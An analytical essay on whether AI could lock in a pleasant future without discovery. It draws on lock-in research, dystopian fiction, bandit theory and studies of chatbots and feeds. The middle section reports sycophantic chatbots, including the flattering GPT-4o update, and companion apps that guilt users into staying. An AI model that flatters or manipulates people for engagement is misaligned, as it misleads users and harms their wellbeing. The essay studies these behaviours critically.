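# The fear that AI could lock in a pleasant future without discovery

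## What the fear is and the four steps it depends on

Familiar worries about artificial intelligence (AI) include lost jobs, fake news, autonomous weapons and human extinction. A smaller group of writers worries about a future in which AI works well. In that future, people are safe and comfortable and machines supply whatever they enjoy, but hardly anyone finds out, makes or tries anything new. A *sterile future* is any long-lasting future in which little or nothing new appears, however pleasant it is. *Discovery* means finding new knowledge, methods, art or ways of living, whether people or machines do it. *Human inquiry* is discovery that people do themselves.

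The fear also depends on the idea of *lock-in*, a state in which some feature of the world, such as its ruling values or beliefs, is very likely to persist for a very long time. Formation Research, an organisation that studies lock-in, takes this sense of the word from the researcher Lukas Finnveden and defines it more formally. A feature is locked in if it stays constant, within some margin of error, from one time to a much later one. The margin is needed because nothing stays exactly the same. The Great Wall of China, for example, is still the same wall even though it has lost some of its bricks. Under this definition, a lock-in can be good or bad. One of the group's candidates for a good one is a permanent rule against banning criticism, which would leave everything else open to challenge.

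Outlook India's *The Most Dangerous Risk Of AI*, an essay on what it calls the "end of surprise", is the plainest recent statement of the fear. Human cultures are messy and contradictory, and that mess has produced jazz, physics, democracies and dictatorships. AI optimises, which means it searches for the single best answer. If AI came to settle how people govern themselves, design technology, explore space and think about morality, that variety could be reduced to one path. The path might look peaceful and fair, so few people would resist it, and a system that does not age and can copy and defend itself might never lose control. The essay's proposed remedies are several competing AI systems, some room for chance, and AI that leaves part of life unoptimised.

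That essay does not discuss pleasure. Its frozen world is efficient and free of conflict, but whether anyone enjoys it is left open. Pleasure came up in *AI AGENTS EMERGENCY DEBATE* (2025), an episode of the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* whose guests were Amjad Masad, the founder and chief executive of the software company Replit, the biologist Bret Weinstein and the entrepreneur Daniel Priestley. Near the end they discussed the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why a universe so large shows no sign of other civilisations. One suggestion was that advanced civilisations invent a technology of endless pleasure or simulation and then lose the motive to explore. The absence of visible civilisations is weak evidence for this, because it is also consistent with the two other explanations raised in the discussion, that civilisations destroy themselves and that aliens are watching us from a distance.

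### Older versions

Hardly any of this fear is new. In chapter 16 of Aldous Huxley's 1932 novel *Brave New World*, the Controller Mustapha Mond explains to three dissidents why his world state restricts science. Citizens are happy because conditioning has fitted each of them to a caste and a job, and a drug called soma relieves any remaining unhappiness. Any discovery might upset that fit, so science has to stay "chained and muzzled". Researchers may work only on immediate problems, and Mond compares their science to a cookery book to which nobody may add a recipe without permission. An office holds thousands of plans for labour-saving processes that the state declines to use, because a trial of the four-hour working day in Ireland led only to unrest and more soma use.

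Mond knows what he is giving up, because he was a good physicist who did some forbidden research when young. He chose a place in government over exile to an island where he could have continued. He says the controls began after a war fought with anthrax bombs, when people would accept almost anything for a quiet life. In *Brave New World Revisited*, Huxley later described the drug as what made servitude acceptable.

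Friedrich Nietzsche had described the citizen of such a world half a century earlier. In the prologue to *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, the prophet Zarathustra warns a crowd about the "last man", who has small pleasures by day and by night, looks after his health, and takes a little poison for pleasant dreams. He is clever and knows all that has happened, but he asks "What is a star?" and blinks. Nobody rules him, because ruling and obeying are both too much trouble. Zarathustra means the description as an insult, but the crowd shouts back that it would like to become these last men.

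Forster's short story *The Machine Stops* (1909) imagines this person living inside a technology. People live alone in cells, a global Machine meets all their needs, and most of them are glad of it because they distrust first-hand experience. When the lecturer Vashti crosses the world by airship, the natural wonders below do not interest her and she murmurs "No ideas here", a line singled out in the Los Angeles Times article *A great author foresaw our discontent with the 'Internet of Things'* (2015). Later the authorities abolish the respirators that allow visits to the surface. A few lecturers complain that they have lost their subject matter, then find that a lecture on the sea is just as stimulating when they compile it from other lectures. One of them tells an applauding audience to "Beware of first-hand ideas!" Meanwhile each worker understands his own duties better and his neighbour's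 less, until nobody understands the Machine as a whole and nobody can mend it when it begins to fail.

Fiction can show that a state of affairs is coherent, and sometimes how its parts would hold together, but not that it is likely. These three works also differ on how long such a state would last. Nietzsche says the last man "liveth longest" but gives no mechanism. Huxley gives several, including conditioning, caste and exile. In Forster's story, people lose the knowledge that keeps them comfortable, and their world collapses. A contented society without curiosity might be fragile unless something other than its citizens keeps it running. The main thing AI adds to the old story is that, if capable enough, it could do this.

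### Why a near miss might be dangerous

Another argument is that maximising is dangerous in itself. Its best-known illustration is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that is given the harmless task of making paperclips and is so capable that it uses the whole world to make them. Some critics of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its members' money and careers, have applied this argument to the movement. They say that if its members equate good with happiness and set out to maximise happiness, the movement becomes a maximiser made up of people, which is dangerous however kind the motive.

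The argument is that any working definition of happiness will differ a little from what people care about. When effort is weak, the difference hardly shows, because increasing happiness as defined also tends to increase what people care about. The gap grows with effort, much as an arrow that leaves the bow one degree off misses by about 17 centimetres at 10 metres and by about 17 metres at a kilometre. Happiness is an appealing thing to maximise because people can roughly measure it, but whatever the measure leaves out gets no weight when resources run short. Suppose a planner divides 100 units of effort between comfort and research and gets credit only for comfort. A half-hearted planner would leave the research budget alone out of habit, while a thorough one would put all 100 units into comfort.

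Both illustrations are incomplete, because an archer can correct her aim after the first shot, and a planner who finds that research produces comfort will keep funding it. So the strong claim, that any wrong target ends in disaster if someone pursues it hard enough, holds only where the neglected good competes with the target and nobody can correct the course. The critics accept part of this. They think a happiness-maximising movement does a lot of good while its power is limited, and they would keep it safe by having many maximisers with different aims check one another. Outlook India proposes much the same remedy with its competing systems.

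### The four steps

Taken together, these sources contain an argument with four premises:

1. AI systems, or the people who own them, come to aim at pleasure or at some stand-in for it, such as reported satisfaction or time spent with a product.
2. Discovery shrinks as a result.
3. The result becomes permanent.
4. The resulting future is far worse than one that humanity could have had.

The first three steps are forecasts, so evidence can support or weaken them. The fourth is a claim about value, which measuring what AI does could not settle by itself.

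The fear needs all three forecasts to come true, so its probability is that of the first, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two. Illustrative estimates of 50, 40 and 20 per cent would give 4 per cent overall. The second and third estimates have to be conditional because the forecasts may affect one another. A society that has stopped producing new ideas has fewer occasions to change its mind, so permanence could be more likely once discovery has shrunk. If Forster was right, it could instead be less likely.

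Three views of value differ on the fourth premise. *Hedonism* is the view that how well a life goes depends only on how good or bad its experiences feel. Jeremy Bentham gave the classic statement of it in 1789, when he called pain and pleasure the two "sovereign masters" of mankind. An *objective-list view* holds that things such as knowledge, friendship and achievement also make a life go well, whether or not they bring pleasure. *Open-ended value* is the view that a good future has no fixed best state and must keep producing new knowledge, forms of life or ideals.

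A hedonist could accept the first three premises and welcome the outcome, even if it consisted of happiness machines, beings designed to feel bliss and do little else. Someone who holds an objective-list view would mind the loss of knowledge and achievement, but might be satisfied with a world in which each generation masters old mathematics and plays old music superbly. The end of novelty is a loss in its own right only on the open-ended view, which Outlook India takes.

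A small calculation in *A Philosophical Inquiry Into Whether Utopia Becomes a Trap of Boredom* makes the dependence plain. It scores a life by adding a weighted measure of happiness, H, to a weighted measure of meaning, M. A life in a world like the present one scores 0.58. In a future of "hedonic stasis" almost all pain has gone (H = 0.95) and so has almost all meaning (M = 0.05), and a life scores 0.41, a fall of 29 per cent. If the weights sum to one, that figure implies 0.4 for happiness and 0.6 for meaning. Raise the weight on meaning to 0.8 and the score drops to 0.23. Lower it to zero, as a hedonist would, and the same future scores 0.95, better than any present with more pain in it. The verdict comes from the weights, and the weights are what the parties disagree about. (The essay then multiplies its result by a quadrillion future lives, but 10 billion people over 100,000 years make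 a quadrillion years of life, which is nearer ten trillion lives. The slip changes the size of the total and leaves its sign alone.)

Outlook India goes beyond the fourth premise and calls lock-in worse than extinction. This needs a further argument, because a future can fall far short of the best available and still be much better than nothing, and extinction also ends human surprises. The claim would be easier to defend if the locked-in system spread through space and prevented other life from producing anything new, which may be what the essay means by a "sterilised" cosmos. Even then, the claim would hold only if the lives inside the system counted for very little.

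### Two routes and three endings

A sterile future could come about because somebody builds a pleasure-maximising order and enforces it, as Mond's government does, or it could develop without anyone choosing it. Forster says that his Central Committee announced each change without causing it, and that it yielded to pressure whose source no one knew. Formation Research also distinguishes between deliberate and accidental lock-in.

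The deliberate route and drift need different evidence. The deliberate route requires a person, group or AI system with the aim, the power to impose it and some means of keeping it in place. The means might be institutions enforced by an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do nearly all mental tasks at least as well as people. Drift requires only that many small choices favor the same outcome and that nothing counteracts them. A company tuning its chatbot to keep customers happy is some evidence for drift, but almost no evidence about whether anyone is planning a world state.

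Whether people want the result is a separate question from how it comes about. According to Formation Research, the philosopher Toby Ord divides permanent dystopias into those that nobody wants but people can't coordinate to change, those that a small group enforces on the rest, and those that people want because they are misguided. Most inhabitants of Forster's world, which arises by drift, want it, as do most inhabitants of Huxley's, which is designed and whose state has conditioned them to want it. Popular approval therefore would not show which route a society had taken, and it would not reassure anyone who shares Zarathustra's worry.

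The second premise is similarly ambiguous, because discovery can end if somebody suppresses it, if people give it up while machines carry on, or if there is little left to find.

If a government closes its virology institutes, that is evidence of suppression. If anything, it suggests that there was more to learn, since nobody needs to forbid a discovery that cannot be made. Mond's thousands of unused plans in *Brave New World* are another example. If mathematicians stop proving theorems because machines prove them faster, and the journals fill with machine proofs, human inquiry has collapsed but discovery as a whole has grown. Discovery can also stop because nothing is left to find. Nobody has found a new continent since the first sightings of Antarctica in 1820 because all the continents are already on the map, not because of a ban or a loss of curiosity.

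If human authors published half as many scientific papers in 2040 as they do today, the cause might be censorship, delegation to machines or exhausted fields. To tell which, an observer would have to check what the law forbids, what the machines are finding, and how much researchers still discover for a given amount of effort. The remedies also differ, because repealing a ban won't help if people no longer care to inquire, and teaching curiosity won't revive an exhausted field.

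### Its place among existential catastrophes

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped found the study of existential risks, defined them in 2013 as risks that threaten to end Earth's intelligent life early or to permanently destroy most of its potential for a desirable future. The second half of the definition includes catastrophes that kill nobody. He distinguished four kinds of existential risk. The first is *human extinction*. In the second, *permanent stagnation*, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which it has invented all major technologies. In *flawed realisation*, humanity reaches that point, but in a way that is dismal and cannot be fixed. In *subsequent ruination*, it reaches that point with good prospects but later ruins them.

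The fear falls under Bostrom's second kind, permanent stagnation, or his third, flawed realisation, depending on how discovery ends. A regime like Mond's, which halts research early and keeps it halted, would be permanent stagnation. If people stop inquiring while machines go on inventing, technology may well mature, and a bad outcome would then be flawed realisation. If discovery stops because hardly anything remains to be found, technology has matured by definition, and whether the future is flawed depends on the fourth premise. Bostrom's scheme doesn't settle this, because the word "desirable" in his definition already assumes a view of value. A hedonist and a believer in open-ended value could both use the scheme and classify the same contented world differently.

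The concept of existential catastrophe is also less settled than its wide use suggests. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds that its meaning is not completely clear. One question she raises is whether to define it as a loss of potential or a loss of expected value. The choice makes a practical difference for the drifting route, because a comfortable society that could still change course, but almost certainly will not, has kept its potential and lost most of its expected value. The catastrophe has not happened yet if it is defined by lost potential, but it may have happened long before anyone noticed if it is defined by lost expected value.

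## Whether today's AI products are being steered towards pleasure

The first premise is that AI systems, or their owners, come to aim at pleasure or a proxy for it. No company can tune a product to pleasure directly, because companies can only tune to what they can record, and they cannot record pleasure. Discussions of the subject often conflate four different targets.

*Approval* is a favourable rating of an answer, such as a thumbs-up. *Time spent* covers minutes of use, messages sent and days a person comes back. *Satisfied preferences* means people get what they want, including things they want for next year and things that are no fun to obtain. *Felt pleasure* is how good people's experiences feel.

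An invented example shows how much a user's feedback, her pleasure and what she wants can differ. Amira asks a chatbot whether she should leave her job and open a café. Answer A praises the plan, so she gives it a thumbs-up and feels good all evening. Answer B shows that she would have to sell 210 coffees a day to break even, given costs of £12,600 a month and a profit of £2 a cup. It annoys her and gets no thumbs-up, but she spends twenty minutes checking the figures and keeps her savings, which is what she wanted. Later she opens a video app. Feed C plays short clips until she stops. She likes a dozen of them, stays for ninety minutes and goes to bed late, feeling flat. Feed D offers a forty-minute programme that she had been looking forward to. She enjoys it, forgets to like it and is asleep by the time she had planned.

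| Target | Better answer | Better feed |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A (praise) | C (clips) |
| Time spent | B (figures) | C (clips) |
| Satisfied preferences | B (figures) | D (programme) |
| Felt pleasure | A (praise) | D (programme) |

Each target leads to a different pair. Evidence that a product is being steered towards one target is therefore weak evidence about the others until somebody has measured both.

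### How the targets get into products

User approval influences language models during training. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the factors in the company's scores, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for its models (the Model Spec), and whether users like it.

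Developers often turn people's preferences into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a score, r, and puts the probability that a judge prefers the first of two answers at 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). An answer that leads by one point has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises that to 88 per cent. The formula doesn't include the judge's reasons, so an answer that wins because it is flattering gets the same credit as one that wins because it is true.

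Time spent is most openly a target in social products. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta built the models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and optimised them "directly for product engagement metrics". Meta tracks breadth, which is roughly how regularly people use the characters, and depth, which is how much their users use them. Because these metrics describe groups of users and cannot score a single reply, Meta trained other models to stand in for them. The main one learned from annotators who ranked replies by how engaging they were, and others predicted signals such as whether a user would write again within ten minutes. Meta then tested each new version on randomly chosen users for seven days. Seven of the eight versions it released after the July 2024 launch raised engagement, the best of them by 8.8 per cent in breadth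 and 19.4 per cent in depth.

The exception, version 12, bears on the argument that maximising is dangerous in itself. On conversations from real users, the scoring model rated its replies above the previous version's 70.7 per cent of the time, well above the usual range, but breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9 per cent. The team had optimised so hard for the model's scores that they no longer tracked even engagement. The team noticed this, and now aims for a win rate of about 60 per cent and treats anything over 65 as a warning.

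On a subscription plan without advertisements, Netflix earns nothing from an extra hour of viewing and needs people to renew. According to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026), Netflix's recommender system, the software that chooses what each user sees, uses plays and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings as proxies for long-term retention. Netflix earns the same revenue whether people renew out of enjoyment, usefulness or habit.

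Memory and personalisation give a product more information to meet whatever target it already has, but they do not add a new target.

### Flattery in chatbots

The best-documented case of an AI product shifting towards winning users' approval is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began a full rollback the next day.

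In its longer account, OpenAI says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery). Memory had made the problem worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a general effect. The checks before release failed because the standard evaluations looked good, the small group of users who tried the model liked it, and no test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive reactions and later admitted that this was a mistake. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

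This is good evidence for drift, because nobody at OpenAI seems to have set out to build a model that flatters users. It is also evidence that drift can be reversed quickly. But the flattery was crude, and OpenAI would have had less reason to act if it had been subtle enough to please people without embarrassing them. Long-term satisfaction is still a judgment by users, made over a longer period. Ignoring thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would not be enough either, since many developers now use a second AI model as the judge. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that when the judge's instructions describe supportiveness or courtesy in terms of validation and avoiding conflict, training can increase a model's tendency to agree with users.

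Flattery is common well beyond that one update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. On posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. The team also had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. Those who were flattered became about 25 per cent more convinced that they were right and 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. Even so, they rated the model about 9 per cent higher in quality, according to Cheng and colleagues' preprint (2025), and were more willing to use it again.

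Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that more flattery does not always win more approval from users. They instructed OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy first, flatter gently or flatter heavily, and compared these versions with the default. When a simulated user kept pushing back, the accuracy-first version still answered 81.9 per cent of factual questions correctly, against 59.6 per cent for the default and 8.7 per cent for the heavy flatterer. About 400 people then discussed policy with one of the versions or used it for feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying, but rated the flattering versions no higher than the default. The finished emails were equally good in all four groups. With only about fifty people per version in each task, the experiment could have missed a modest preference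 for extra flattery. On this evidence, a company would lose approval by making its chatbot more candid than the default, and gain little by making it more flattering.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report an apparently conflicting result in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. After 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. But the neutral chatbot was less warm than an ordinary one, because a second step removed affirming language from every reply. The two results are consistent if people dislike losing the warmth they are used to and care little about getting more.

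The same team followed 1,364 people for three weeks, long enough to begin to separate approval from pleasure. Participants felt better after talking with the flattering chatbot than after talking with the others. Its users approved of it, but their general mood over the three weeks was no better than anyone else's. By the end, they were less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with other people.

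### AI companions

Products that offer company are a harder test of this, because feeling good is much of what they sell. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute controlled a model's warmth with a steering vector. This is a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken one trait, so they could set the level of warmth much as a drug trial sets a dose. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a warmer or colder version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

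In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Sadness at saying goodbye grew from week to week, and grew faster with the warm versions. Psychologists distinguish *liking*, the pleasure an experience gives, from *wanting*, the drive to have it again, and the two were diverging. Four weeks of use brought no measurable gain in psychological or social health. Warmth did not make the model seem more helpful, and access to earlier conversations made no difference to how much people liked it. The friendliest version appealed less than a moderately friendly one.

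Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on how much they behaved as if seeking a relationship with the user. The average rose by nearly a point a year on a ten-point scale. General-purpose chatbots were therefore showing more of a behaviour that becomes less appealing over time. This is probably because developers judge answers by their short-term appeal.

Longer studies point to lower well-being among heavy users but cannot show what causes it. Fang (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, reports a four-week trial with 981 people, run with OpenAI. Heavier daily use was associated with more loneliness, more dependence and less socialising. The experimenters chose the type of chatbot and the topics, but participants chose how much to talk, and lonely people may simply talk more. *Living with AI Companions* (2026)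 surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It links sustained companionship to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. The statistical correction for the many who dropped out depends on assumptions about who left and why.

Some evidence suggests that AI companions are less habit-forming than their reputation. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had one group chat with the companion Replika for three weeks while another played word games. A review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), describes a trial of this design with 183 people in which the word games had proved more habit-forming four weeks after the trial ended. The same review reports an audit of six companion apps. When users said goodbye, five of the apps responded with guilt,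 hints of something the user would miss, or role-play of restraining the user. These tactics made people stay longer, but an app that aimed at its users' pleasure would have little reason to make them feel guilty.

### Feeds of AI-made video

An endless, personalized feed of AI-made entertainment is the closest product on the market to the technology of endless pleasure that the podcast guests imagined. Meta launched one, Vibes, in September 2025, and by February 2026 it was testing a separate app for it in Brazil and Mexico. Meta cited strong early interest but gave no usage numbers (Kumari, 2026, *Meta AI's Vibes video feed may soon get separate smartphone app*). It reported that people made three times as much content in its AI app in late 2025 as a year earlier, but for most of that year users had no easy way to make such videos, according to Social Media Today's *Meta’s Testing a Standalone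 AI Video App*.

OpenAI's rival app, Sora, was short-lived. It launched with the video model announced in *Sora 2 is here* (2025), and a notice on the same page gives 26 April 2026 as the date from which the app was no longer available. *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive lost three hours of a Saturday to TikTok while studying it for Sora. According to the article's summary, OpenAI closed Sora because it used too much computing power, although the headline implies that the reason was the addictiveness of such feeds. If the summary is right, OpenAI had better uses for its chips than an entertainment feed, but that could change if video generation needed less computing power.

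### Whether recommenders narrow what people consume

Improving Netflix's recommender made viewing slightly more varied in the largest recent experiment, contrary to the common worry that software tuned to hold attention will serve everyone the same few proven hits. Over 60 days in early 2025, Netflix gave some of 8.56 million subscribers every improvement to its recommender and kept the rest on the old version. Aridor and colleagues, all Netflix employees at the time, report that the improvements raised viewing hours by 0.37 per cent and the number of different titles each person played by 1.2 per cent. Concentration of plays fell by 1.2 per cent on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of each title's squared share of plays. A catalogue where one title takes every play scores 1, and an even split between two scores 0.5.

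Their explanation is that a recommender falls back on popular titles when it has too little information about a viewer's taste, and a better recommender needs to do this less often. The gains went to moderately popular titles. The least-watched half of the catalogue gained almost nothing, because too few people watch those titles for the software to predict who would like them.

Other work mostly agrees. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates that replacing Netflix's system with a popularity ranking would cut engagement by 12 per cent and sharply reduce variety. In the simulations of *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), music listeners' habits became clearly more varied as they relied more on recommendations, while the effect on Amazon shoppers was mild and depended on the algorithm. *Shape Your Feed* (2026) tested a video feed that users could correct by tapping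 suggested preferences. Users rejected fewer videos, and their viewing in areas new to them rose by 0.16 per cent. These studies cover choice among things that already exist and don't address whether chatbots homogenise ideas.

Variety does not guarantee that people get what they want. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a short-video platform that tried to reduce late-night use by showing clips of celebrities telling viewers to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and total use by 2.18 per cent, and the effect lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. The software had been showing some people too few celebrity clips to detect that they liked them, and it used the responses to the campaign to adjust its recommendations. Luo and colleagues call the result a better match between people and content. It was better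 as measured by clicks, but perhaps not for viewers who wanted to be asleep. The platform chose the goal of reducing late-night use, so the experiment does not show how many viewers shared it.

### Products with other aims

Much of the industry's money goes into agents that write software and do other office work. A firm that pays for a coding agent wants a program that runs, and it can test whether the program does, so flattering the programmer doesn't improve the result. These agents are steered towards something close to satisfying preferences, though the preferences are the buyer's and not necessarily those of the people the work affects. Even Nie and colleagues remark that researchers have paid far less attention to social chat than to assistants meant to be knowledgeable and useful. The aim of work agents matters to the fear of a locked-in future because an AI able to run a society's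 institutions would more plausibly develop from them than from companion apps.

The laboratories also state aims other than engagement. OpenAI says its goal for ChatGPT is to help people explore ideas, make decisions and envision possibilities, and it discourages sycophancy in its Model Spec. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, the AI company Anthropic tells Claude not to flatter people or optimise for engagement or reliance. Such documents are weak evidence of what a product will do, since OpenAI's rule against sycophancy was already in force when the company released the flattering GPT-4o. But they give staff and critics a standard to appeal to, and OpenAI measured its own failure against that rule.

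### The premise on each route

The deliberate route requires somebody who wants to arrange the world around pleasure, and this evidence doesn't point to any such person or company. Meta's engineers pursued engagement on purpose, but wanting people to chat more with AI characters is very different from wanting to govern those people.

The evidence supports a narrower claim about drift than the premise makes. User approval and time spent already shape consumer chatbots and feeds, sometimes against their makers' stated intentions, and firms that compete for users have reason to allow this. The premise that AI products are steered towards "some stand-in for pleasure" is partly true of these chatbots and feeds today, but much less true of agents that do paid work.

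These measures are poor stand-ins for pleasure, however. In the longer trials they stopped tracking felt pleasure within weeks, and a company could keep raising engagement long after that. If this drift continued, people would keep returning to something they enjoy less each time. A hedonist might welcome a future of happiness machines, but would have no more reason than anyone else to welcome this one.

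## Whether a system that maximises pleasure would stop exploring

Suppose a future AI system did aim at felt pleasure and was good at producing it. According to the second premise, discovery would then shrink. One reason to expect this is that a system seems to have no need to keep searching once it has found a very pleasant state. But an even more pleasant state may exist, and the system can find it only by searching. Statisticians and economists have studied the trade-off between using the best known option and searching for a better one since the 1930s, and their results give some support to both sides.

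### When it pays to stop looking

*Exploration* means trying options to find out which is best, and *exploitation* means choosing the one that seems best so far, as Bergemann and Välimäki explain in *Bandit Problems*. The title refers to slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines with unknown odds, and each pull earns money and gives information. Allied analysts failed to solve the problem during the Second World War. According to a story in Jacko's survey *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), somebody proposed dropping it over Germany as intellectual sabotage.

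A planner who wants to please a town faces a similar choice between an old pastime and a new one. The old one gives 0.5 units of pleasure every evening. The new one gives 1 unit on some evenings and nothing on others. A good pastime succeeds on 80 per cent of evenings and a bad one on 20 per cent, and the planner thinks the new one is equally likely to be either. The planner's discount factor is 0.9, so pleasure tomorrow counts for 0.9 times as much as pleasure today, pleasure the day after for 0.81 times as much, and so on. Today therefore carries a tenth of the total weight, and all later days together carry the rest.

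The new pastime also gives 0.5 on average, but trying it provides information too, so the best policy is to try it first. Each success multiplies the odds that it is good by four, and each failure divides them by four. After one failure, the probability that it is good is 0.2, and another try is still barely worthwhile. After two failures, the odds are 1 to 16, a probability of about 0.06.

Another try would now give only 0.24 on average. Suppose, generously, that it also revealed the whole truth about the new pastime. The planner would then enjoy 0.8 a day with probability 0.06 and otherwise go back to 0.5, an average of about 0.52. With a weight of one tenth on the try and nine tenths on the later days, the plan is worth about 0.49 a day, less than the certain 0.5 from the old pastime. The planner therefore goes back to the old pastime. Evenings spent on it reveal nothing about the new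 one, so the planner never changes its belief or tries the new pastime again.

A good pastime has a 0.04 chance (0.2 × 0.2) of failing on its first two evenings, after which the planner gives it up. The planner also gives up later if failures outnumber successes by two, so the total chance of permanently abandoning a good pastime is one in sixteen. Still, no other policy does better with the same information, and this one is worth 0.60 a day.

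In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) proved that a seller who learns about demand by trying different prices may settle on an inferior price and never find out, even when following the best possible policy. Later work extended the result to more options and other kinds of reward. Jacko warns against reading it too broadly because it depends on discounting future rewards. In 1981 Frank Kelly proved that learning is complete when the future counts as much as the present.

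The town shows how much patience matters. With everything else unchanged, a more patient planner puts up with more failures:

| Discount factor | Excess of failures at which the planner gives up | Chance of abandoning a good pastime |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 6% |
| 0.99 | 3 | 1.6% |
| 0.999 | 5 | 0.1% |

Small trials also prolong exploration. Suppose the planner can test the new pastime on one per cent of the town and learn as much as from a full trial. After two failures, the planner could keep testing at that scale and return to a full trial if the next two tests both succeed. The tests would reduce pleasure by about 0.003 units per person, averaged over the whole town, while the expected gain from the chance of a successful return would be about 0.06. The planner would therefore continue, although a long enough run of failures would end even these trials.

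A related puzzle, Pandora's box, shows what sort of exploring a maximiser would do. In the version in Scully and Terenin's *The Gittins Index* (2025), an agent pays to open boxes and then keeps one prize. One box is already open and holds 10. Box A has a one-in-two chance of holding 14, and Box B has a one-in-five chance of holding 18. Otherwise they are empty. Opening either costs 1. A box's *Gittins index* is the guaranteed prize, G, that would make opening the box just break even. For Box A, ½ × (14 − G) = 1, so G is 12. For Box B, ⅕ × (18 − G) = 1, so G is 13.

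The best policy opens the box with the highest index first, so the agent starts with B, although B's average prize is only 3.6 and A's is 7. The agent can always fall back on the 10, so after a bad result it loses only what it paid to open the box, and B offers a larger, though less likely, gain. If opening B cost 2, its index would drop to 8 and the agent would leave it shut. An agent that already held a prize of 14 would open neither box. A pleasure maximiser could therefore back some very speculative research, but would do less of it as its best results improved or as research became more expensive.

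A system that maximises pleasure might still explore more than a crowd of people who each seek their own pleasure. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes groups whose members all prefer to exploit, because anyone who tries a bad option suffers the result while everybody else shares the information. Such groups can converge on an inferior option and more or less give up exploring, and theorists have proved that this can happen in a wide range of learning problems. For example, everyone in a town might wait for a neighbour to try the new restaurant, whereas a system that counted the pleasure of all later diners would send somebody. This argument for the second premise therefore applies much better to drift, where nobody plans for the group, than to a deliberate pleasure-maximising order.

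### Whether boredom is a law of reason

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that most possible maximisers would do "just so much efficient exploration" and then spend most of their time repeating the best thing they had found. He imagines a mind with almost every human value but no dislike of repetition. It would fill all the space it could reach with a single highly optimised experience, replayed until the end of time.

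Yudkowsky argues in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) that an agent could explore without anything like boredom. Evolution may have given people boredom because it made them explore, but people now value novelty for its own sake, much as they value sex even when they use birth control. An agent built differently, such as a paperclip maximiser, would at first put much of its effort into finding better ways to gather resources and make paperclips. As further thinking brought smaller improvements, it would think less and manufacture more, always using the best method it knew.

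He thinks people can happily repeat very basic activities, such as breathing, and very general ones, such as thinking. They want novelty in the activities between these extremes, by which he means a chance to learn something new, so a video game with slightly different colours would not qualify. Commenters on the essay doubted that everyone shares this taste. One said that many people are content to keep winning in the same way year after year, and another contrasted players who enjoy *Mario Kart* thousands of times with players who need each new *Final Fantasy*.

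Tim Tyler, who argued with Yudkowsky about this online, thinks almost any capable agent would develop a kind of boredom, because agents that get stuck repeating themselves fail at their goals. Any agent that has to do science, develop technology and build spaceships needs to try new things. A gold-mining machine would keep digging holes indefinitely, but it would drop a line of research that had stopped producing results. Tyler thinks Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser stops exploring only because the example assumes it has already found everything there was to find. A civilisation expanding through a galaxy would take a very long time to reach that point, because the experiments it needed would be so large.

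Yudkowsky agreed that an ideal agent would solve the exploration problem the same way whatever its goal, but argued that this solution would lead to a worthless future. The agent would spend some resources on finding the most exciting possible moment and the rest on repeating it.

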